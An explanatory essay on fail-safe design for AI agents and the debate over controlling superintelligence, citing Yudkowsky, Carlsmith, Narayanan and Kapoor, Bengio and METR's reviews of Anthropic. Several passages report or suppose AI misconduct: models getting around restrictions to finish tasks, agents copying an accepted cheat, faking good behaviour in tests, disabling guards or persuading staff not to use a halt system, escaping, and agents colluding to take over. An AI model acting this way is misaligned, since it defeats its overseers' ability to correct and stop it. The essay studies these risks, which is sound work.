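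Severe failures can also be missing from the records if nobody connects them with the system. If a model misses a tumour, the patient may die years later without anyone looking at the old scan again. The murder tip remained unknown for so long partly because nobody complained about it. Even a deliberate search can overlook an incident. When Anthropic investigated its cybersecurity tests, its first scan of about 141,000 transcripts missed an incident that came to light later.

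Companies also have reasons to keep quiet. After the accident in San Francisco, Cruise first told the press that its car had hit the woman but not that it had dragged her. Quinn Emanuel found that staff had shown regulators a video of the accident without pointing out the dragging, and attributed this partly to poor leadership and an "us versus them" attitude towards officials. California suspended the company's permits three weeks after the accident, and Cruise later admitted filing a false report with federal regulators. A record based on Cruise's early statements would have described an unavoidable collision caused by a human driver, and engineers elsewhere would have had no reason to check their own cars' rules for pulling over.

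Honest reporting can make a careful company look worse. If one developer searches millions of transcripts and publishes 20 incidents, while another doesn't search and publishes none, the second looks safer by a simple count. Counts also rise as more people use a system. If the number of tasks grows tenfold in a year and the failure rate halves, there are still five times as many failures.

Driverless cars avoid much of this because companies must report even minor crashes, and they publish how many miles their cars drive. For AI agents, a regulator could ask for every blocked or reversed action above a certain severity, and the total number of tasks. Tasks are harder to count than miles because a task can be anything from renaming a file to running a company's accounts, and a rate that mixes the two would be of little use. Separate counts for tasks that can delete data, spend money or contact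 outsiders would be closer to what an insurer or a hospital needs to know.

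## Systems more capable than their overseers

The four conditions for failing safely are easiest to meet with parts such as brakes and cameras, which don't resist repair or deliberately hide their faults. An AI agent might look for actions its guard misses, or try to disable the guard, if it could predict the guard's decisions and being stopped would hinder its goal. OpenAI's halt system refuses all requests if someone tampers with it, but it would still fail if an agent persuaded the staff not to use it.

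Researchers disagree about whether fail-safe design can work against an AI agent more capable than its overseers. The hardest case is *superintelligence*, AI that is far better than people at almost every kind of thinking. Much of the dispute is about *alignment*, the work of giving AI systems goals that match what people want.

### Rules as obstacles

The philosopher Nick Bostrom imagined an AI whose goal is to make as many paperclips as possible. Suppose its designers add a rule that it may make only 10,000 a day. The AI would still have a reason to get around the rule. It could delete the rule, build a second machine without it, or make huge paperclips that later break into thousands of small ones. The designers could forbid all of these plans, but they couldn't forbid plans they hadn't thought of.

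This argument is older than today's language models. A partial answer is for designers to build the limit into the goal itself. If the AI scores one point per paperclip up to 10,000 a day, it gains nothing by making more. Similarly, a salesperson who agrees with a limit on phone calls has no reason to look for ways around it, as one working on commission might.

An AI can keep working without limit even when its goal is limited. An AI told to make 10,000 paperclips might finish and be 99.9% sure that it had counted correctly. Counting again would slightly raise its expected score, and so would protecting the factory from anyone who might close it tomorrow. The designers would have to limit those efforts as well as the goal.

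Current models don't search every possible plan for the one with the highest score, so the thought experiment exaggerates what they do. Claude models did something milder, but for a similar reason, when they got around restrictions that would otherwise have kept them from finishing their tasks.

### Only one attempt

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute argue in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that people will get only one attempt at making superintelligence safe. Adler explains their reasoning in a review of the book. Developers can test their ideas before superintelligence exists, but the ideas must already work by the time it does, because a superintelligence that tried to kill everyone would succeed. For example, it might copy itself across the internet so that nobody could unplug it.

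In *Irretrievability; or, Murphy's Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI*, Yudkowsky (2026) compares the problem to sending probes to Mars. Engineers couldn't visit the Viking 1 lander to repair it, but they could send it new software by radio. In 1982 they sent an update to help its ageing battery, but the update accidentally overwrote the software that pointed its antenna. The lander could then no longer receive a correction.

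The Mars Observer probe shows the limits of testing. NASA lost contact with it three days before it was due to enter Mars orbit. The most likely explanation is that fuel and oxidiser vapour leaked past a valve, collected in the pipes during the 11-month flight, and exploded when the engine restarted. Engineers could test parts in a vacuum chamber on Earth but couldn't reproduce 11 months of weightlessness.

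Yudkowsky's argument about AI has four steps:

1. Developers can safely experiment only on AI that is too weak to kill everyone.
2. If such an AI reasons correctly, it knows that an attack would fail, so it may behave well even if its goals are dangerous.
3. A superintelligence would know that an attack could succeed.
4. Good behaviour in the experiments is therefore weak evidence about superintelligence, and nobody would survive to correct a mistake.

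How an AI behaves while it is weak is poor evidence of how it will behave once it is more capable than its overseers, just as lending someone ten dollars is a poor way to find out whether you can trust them with a billion. Developers can't remove this distribution shift by collecting more data, because they can collect data safely only while the AI is weak. The guarantee of conformal risk control doesn't apply, since it requires new cases to resemble old ones.

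The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy compares failures of superintelligent systems with failures of computer security. A bank that loses money to a hacker can refund its customers and repair its software, but a single failure of a superintelligent system might leave no chance to recover.

The argument requires only that one kind of failure rule out further attempts, however many milder kinds there are. Yudkowsky accepts that people can learn from weaker systems and that a superintelligence could make small mistakes. Similarly, France survived many lost skirmishes with Germany, but in 1940 it couldn't rebuild its border defences and fight the invasion again.

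The argument also needs a reason to think that this failure is likely. Yudkowsky and Soares claim that with current knowledge disaster is the expected result, rather than a small risk that nobody has managed to exclude. They don't demand a proof of safety, and *Are you saying we need provably safe AI?*, a page on their book's website, gives an example of how such a proof could mislead. A program can sometimes change protected computer memory without writing to it, by rapidly changing the memory on either side. A proof that assumes the memory works perfectly would wrongly rule this out.

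### Can people practise first?

Carlsmith (2024), in *On "first critical tries" in AI alignment*, replies that having only one attempt isn't alarming in itself. Anyone who drinks from a new bottle of water has one chance to be right that it isn't deadly, but poison is extremely unlikely. People have also done very hard things on the first attempt, such as landing on the moon, which they practised for in safer conditions that were similar enough to learn from.

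Most of the disagreement is therefore about whether weaker AI is similar enough to superintelligence. In the comments on Yudkowsky's essay, one reader points out that both sides expect to learn something from experiments, but disagree about how much of it will apply to superintelligence. Stories about Mars probes can't settle that, because they don't show how much AI changes as it becomes more capable.

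Developers could try to make tests more realistic by tricking an AI into believing it can escape and watching what it does. *A non-review of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"* argues that the results would still depend on an untested theory of how an AI's thinking changes as it develops. If the AI builds a more capable successor, the successor may not think like the system that developers tested.

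Carlsmith also asks whether the critical moment has to come at all. It comes when AI has a *decisive strategic advantage*, roughly the ability to kill or disempower all humans if it tries. He distinguishes four situations:

- One AI agent could take over alone.
- A group of agents could take over by working together, and they are able to coordinate.
- A group could take over without coordinating if its members all sought power within a short time.
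- A group could take over without coordinating even if its members sought power over a long time.

Carlsmith thinks people may be able to prevent a single agent from gaining such an advantage by keeping the rest of the world strong enough to resist it. But people may need other capable AI agents to do that, for example to defend computer networks. These agents and the one they guard against could then have the advantage together.

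Blocking private communication between agents would make coordination harder, but it wouldn't stop them from acting at the same time for the same reason. A war might give many agents an opportunity at once, or one agent's revolt might encourage the others. Most of Vaid's coding agents copied a teammate's cheat that had been accepted, which shows that behaviour can spread quickly without a plan. Failures are easier to contain when they happen further apart. If two agents escape six months apart, people may have dealt with the first before the second gets out.

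### The case for gradual correction

In 2019, the research group AI Impacts interviewed Rohin Shah, then a doctoral student at the University of California, Berkeley. According to Bergal's summary, he gave a 90% chance that AI would be safe without extra work by safety researchers. He expected AI to develop fairly gradually, so developers would notice and correct problems. He also expected systems to become easier to understand as they became more capable, because they would rely on the same features of the world as people do.

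Shah warned against taking the number too seriously and said that on another day he might have answered 80% or 95%. The number covers only the danger of an AI pursuing a goal that conflicts with what people want. It is optimistic only by the standards of this debate, since a 10% chance of disaster is 100 million times the one-in-a-billion limit that some safety standards set for critical subsystems.

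In the essay *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that people can control advanced AI much as they control other technologies. They distinguish an AI's capability from its power to change the world. They expect capability to keep growing but think people can limit that power.

One limit is that an AI has to earn trust in minor tasks before anyone gives it important ones. If someone told a robot to get paperclips from a shop as quickly as possible, and it ignored traffic laws or stole the paperclips, its makers would withdraw it long before it controlled a factory.

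Narayanan and Kapoor would also use familiar engineering methods, such as limiting an agent's access to what its task requires and making sure people can reverse its actions. Another is the circuit breaker. After automated trading contributed to a sudden stock market crash in 2010, regulators added circuit breakers that halt trading when prices move too far, whatever the cause.

Narayanan and Kapoor's broader strategy is *resilience*, which means preparing society to limit the damage from failures it can't predict. Email filters, for example, can block fraudulent messages whether a person or an AI wrote them. They also favour spreading AI among many companies, so that a single flaw can't affect everything. They admit that this could make a superintelligence harder to control, but consider that danger much more speculative than the concentration of power. Their analysis excludes military AI.

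### Warning signs and speed

The argument from minor tasks works well for careless systems. Suppose an AI has to pass five trials before a company lets it make payments, and each trial exposes a careless system 90% of the time. If the trials are independent, a careless system passes all five once in 100,000 attempts. But a system that can tell trials from real use, and behaves well only in trials, passes all five every time.

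Even an honest system can pass tests it should fail. Narayanan and Kapoor describe a tool for predicting sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, that did well in its developer's tests but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. It relied partly on whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, which often happened only after the doctor suspected sepsis.

They regard deception as an engineering problem. Developers can examine a model's internal workings, and better AI helps them detect deception. The researcher Sam Marks adds that models may try to deceive people before they are good at it, which would give developers some chances to learn. Yudkowsky's argument applies if the attempts stop being visible before developers know how to prevent them.

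Recent events give some support to both sides. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, reports that OpenAI and Anthropic both slowed some training after a series of incidents, which is the kind of response Shah expected. But she says it is hard to tell whether training has made models safer or taught them to do well on the companies' safety tests.

Companies can also be slow to notice warnings. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that the company's first scan of its cybersecurity tests missed a break-in that happened in January 2026 and came to light only in August. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists two further weaknesses in its evidence: models may recognise tests more often than the company believes, and their abilities and tendencies might change suddenly as they get larger.

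Whether late warnings are good enough depends on how quickly developers can correct a problem compared with how quickly models improve. Another reader of Yudkowsky's essay compares this to steering a vehicle, which stays on course only if the driver corrects it faster than it drifts. Suppose a developer needs six months to find and fix a dangerous tendency. If a much more capable model appears every two years, there is time for four rounds of correction before the next one. If a new model appears every three months, two arrive by the time the first correction is finished.

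Narayanan and Kapoor argue that progress in the laboratory matters less than how fast people adopt AI, and that safety rules slow adoption in hospitals and other high-risk settings. Slow adoption offers less protection against AI that does research for the company that built it, because the company can use it without waiting for regulators or customers.

In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low. But METR found it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold, which gives little warning if experts can't agree on whether a model has passed it.

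Outsiders may also be unable to check. Anthropic shared a large amount of private data for METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, but removed from the published version most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to avoid helping other developers move faster.

### The off-switch game

A machine with a goal has a reason to resist being switched off if it expects to achieve more by staying on. *The Off-Switch Game* (2017), by the computer scientist Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, shows how uncertainty can remove that reason. In the paper's model, a machine tries to do what is best for a person but doesn't know exactly what that is. It can take an action, switch itself off, or propose the action and let the person decide.

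Suppose the action is worth +10 to the person with probability 0.6 and −20 with probability 0.4. The machine can expect these results:

- If it acts, the average is 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 20 = −2.
- If it switches itself off, the result is 0.
- If it defers to a person who knows the action's value, the person allows the good action and stops the bad one, so the average is 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = +6.

The machine does best by letting the person decide whether to switch it off. But if it is certain that the action is worth 10, it gets 10 whether it acts or defers to the person, so it gains nothing by deferring.

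Real people also make mistakes. If the person makes the wrong decision with probability *e*, the average from deferring falls to 6 − 14*e*. This is still better than switching off as long as *e* is below about 43%. A more confident machine can tolerate much less human error:

| Machine's confidence that the action is worth +10 | Average if it acts | Average if it defers to a perfect judge | Human error rate above which deferring no longer pays |
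|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | −2 | 6 | 43% |
| 95% | 8.5 | 9.5 | 9.5% |
| 99% | 9.7 | 9.9 | 2% |
| 100% | 10 | 10 | 0% |

When the machine is 99% confident, deferring to a person adds only 0.2 points, even if the person is never wrong. If waiting for an answer loses 0.3 points, the machine does better by acting without asking.

This is a problem when the machine's confidence is unjustified. Designers might build in a wrong measure of what people want, and the machine could then be certain that an action is worth +10 when its real value is −20. It would have no reason to defer, even though the off switch is needed. The game therefore gives designers a good reason to keep a machine uncertain about its goal, but it doesn't show how to make that uncertainty accurate.

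The game also gives switching off a value of zero, which assumes that a safe state exists. If a machine is flying an aircraft, switching it off could be the worst choice.

### Bengio's cautious guard

In *Towards a Cautious Scientist AI with Convergent Safety Bounds*, Yoshua Bengio (2024) proposes putting the uncertainty into a guard instead. Many theories can fit the same data, but ordinary training tends to settle on one of them, so the model can be confidently wrong. The guard would consider every plausible theory and block an action if the risk of harm under any of them was too high.

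Suppose an AI proposes releasing a new microbe to clean up an oil spill. The guard gives each theory about the microbe a weight, which is the probability that the theory is true given the data. It then multiplies the weight by the chance of serious harm if the theory is true:

| Theory | Weight | Chance of harm if true | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| The microbe dies once the oil is gone | 90% | 0.01% | 0.009% |
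| It survives but stays in the area | 9% | 0.1% | 0.009% |
| It spreads and destroys other sea life | 1% | 50% | 0.5% |

If the threshold is 0.1%, the guard blocks the release because of the third theory. A model that relied only on the most likely theory would estimate the risk at 0.01% and go ahead.

This rule limits the real risk if the true theory is on the list. Let *w* be the true theory's weight, *p* the real chance of harm and *t* the threshold. An action passes only if *w* × *p* is at most *t*, so *p* can be at most *t*/*w*. With a threshold of 0.1% and a weight of 10%, the real chance of harm is at most 1%. If the true theory has a weight of only 0.1%, the limit is 100%, so the rule gives no protection.

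The weights come from *Bayesian inference*, a method for updating probabilities as evidence arrives. Simpler theories start with more weight. Each extra bit needed to describe a theory halves its starting weight, so a theory that takes ten more bits than another starts with about 1/1,000 of the other's weight. A theory then gains weight when it fits the evidence better than its rivals do.

A working guard would need genuine data, good estimates of the weights and the ability to recognise harm. Bengio would have it consider every plausible meaning of "harm" found in human writing rather than train it on labelled examples, because it might learn the details of the examples instead of the general idea. Blocking an action must also be safe, as it is for most proposals to release a microbe but not for every proposal to treat a dying patient.

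If the guard gives weight to a false theory, it may block a harmless action, which is usually only a nuisance. Overlooking a true theory is far more dangerous. If the guard leaves out the third theory about the microbe, the highest remaining product in the table is 0.009%, and the guard allows the release. Drawing more theories from the same network may not help, because the network rarely or never produces the missing one.

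Bengio suggests searching deliberately for unusual theories and making sure the guard considers every theory in the scientific literature. The guard would then miss only dangers that people have also missed. He argues that more computing power could in principle reduce the remaining errors towards zero. But a superintelligence might find dangerous plans that no human theory covers, and these are the plans the guard would most need to detect.

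Bengio would use the same network to choose actions and to act as the guard that checks them. The system then couldn't deliberately exploit a theory its guard didn't know, although it could still cause harm by accident. This advantage disappears if the guard checks a separate, more capable agent.

*Scientist AI* is Bengio's name for a system that explains observations and answers questions without pursuing goals of its own. It could do research or act as a guard for AI agents. In 2025 he founded a nonprofit, LawZero, to develop it. Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, describe a long-term plan to train the system from scratch and expect it to be much less capable than ordinary models for the foreseeable future. Bengio's mathematics describes an ideal that a real network can only approximate, and he presents efficient, reliable inference as a goal of the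 research.

### Seven techniques and seven ways to fail

If no single technique is reliable enough, developers can combine several, but this helps only if the techniques fail in different situations.

To see how much the weaknesses overlap, Dung and Mai compared seven alignment techniques against seven conditions that might defeat them:

- Developers won't accept the cost of making a system safe.
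- AI becomes extremely capable or improves in sudden jumps.
- Models start to fake good behaviour early in training.
- AI systems collude with one another.
- Training on a narrow bad task makes a model misbehave much more widely, as happened with models trained to write insecure code.
- Judging an answer is not much easier than producing it.
- A model draws dangerous lessons from its safety training and misbehaves in new situations.

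The table gives their verdicts:

| Technique | How it works | Conditions that may defeat it | Unclear |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human feedback | People rate a model's answers, and training favours the ones they like | 5 | 0 |
| AI feedback | An AI rates the answers using written principles | 6 | 0 |
| Weak-to-strong training | A weaker supervisor trains a more capable model | 6 | 0 |
| Debate | Two AIs argue opposite sides and a person picks the winner | 5 | 1 |
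| Representation engineering | Researchers find and change patterns inside a model linked to ideas such as honesty | 2 | 0 |
| Scientist AI | A system explains and predicts without pursuing goals | 1 | 2 |
| Iterated amplification | A person splits hard tasks among weaker AIs, and a new AI learns from the combined work | 2 | 0 |

Human feedback, AI feedback and weak-to-strong training are the easiest methods to add to current models. Almost all their weaknesses are the same, so someone who combined all three might feel much safer than they were. Scientist AI and iterated amplification share fewer of those weaknesses, but they would cost much more or make the system less capable, so companies racing each other may not use them.

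Dung and Mai see promise in combining debate with representation engineering. Debate might expose early deception, while representation engineering avoids most of debate's other weaknesses. Neither protects against a model learning dangerous lessons from safety training, and nobody knows how well the two would work together.

The counts are rough judgements. Dung and Mai are more pessimistic in their discussion than in their summary table, saying that deception and collusion could also affect iterated amplification and that very high capability could defeat Scientist AI. The counts also weight all seven conditions equally. Most importantly for fail-safe design, the comparison leaves out monitoring and other outside controls, which Dung and Mai consider promising additions because they work so differently from the techniques compared.

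### What would engineers need to know?

Steven Byrnes, a physicist who works on AI safety, has asked what the field can learn from high-reliability engineering, the methods used to build machines that must almost never fail. These methods are most useful when engineers know what a machine should do, where it will operate and why its design should work. It is hard to see how anyone could specify these things for an AI meant to invent technologies that nobody has imagined.

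Yudkowsky makes a similar point by imagining someone asking an aerospace engineer to make a contagious virus that stops people from ageing. The engineer would refuse, because careful checking can make a sound design reliable but can't replace a missing theory of how the virus would work. Yudkowsky thinks the people who build AI understand their systems too poorly to even begin that kind of checking.

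Good theory isn't enough either. According to a comment on his essay, at least two people had calculated before the 1986 Chernobyl disaster that a reactor of that type could explode under certain conditions. The designers recognised the hazard, and the manuals told operators to avoid those conditions. But the control panel didn't show the value they needed to watch. A computer in another building had to calculate it, so the operators had no reliable way to see the danger coming.

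David Manheim, an AI safety researcher, argues that nobody can call a system safe without specifying what would count as unsafe. Engineers can call a bridge safe for 20-tonne lorries because they know which loads would damage it. A general AI model has no such limit if its developer hasn't said which uses and results are unacceptable. Calling it safe may then mean only that it passed the tests its developer happened to run.

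Lukas Gloor, who studies how to prevent suffering on a very large scale, uses "fail-safe" in a different sense, for measures that make the worst outcomes less bad if alignment fails. An AI that killed everyone would be terrible, but one that also created huge numbers of suffering minds would be even worse. Work to rule out the second outcome could be valuable even if it did nothing to prevent the first. Such measures reduce the severity of a failure and don't require the AI to reach a safe state.

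### Safety that depends on limited ability

In its August 2026 report, Anthropic argued that the risk of a catastrophe from misaligned behaviour by its models was low as of July. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed that argument for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that the risk was low, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited and less because of Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training.

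The reviewers called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". Examples omitted from the public version also led them to think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Their review was fairly brief and relied entirely on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic had the right to block or redact the review, but removed nothing.

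Limited ability protects against harm, which is why an app that can only recognise hot dogs is safe. A model can lose this protection by becoming more capable, even if nothing breaks, and existing safeguards don't get stronger as the model does. A developer that relies on limited ability therefore needs to know when its models are about to become capable enough to be dangerous. METR was not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher level of risk.
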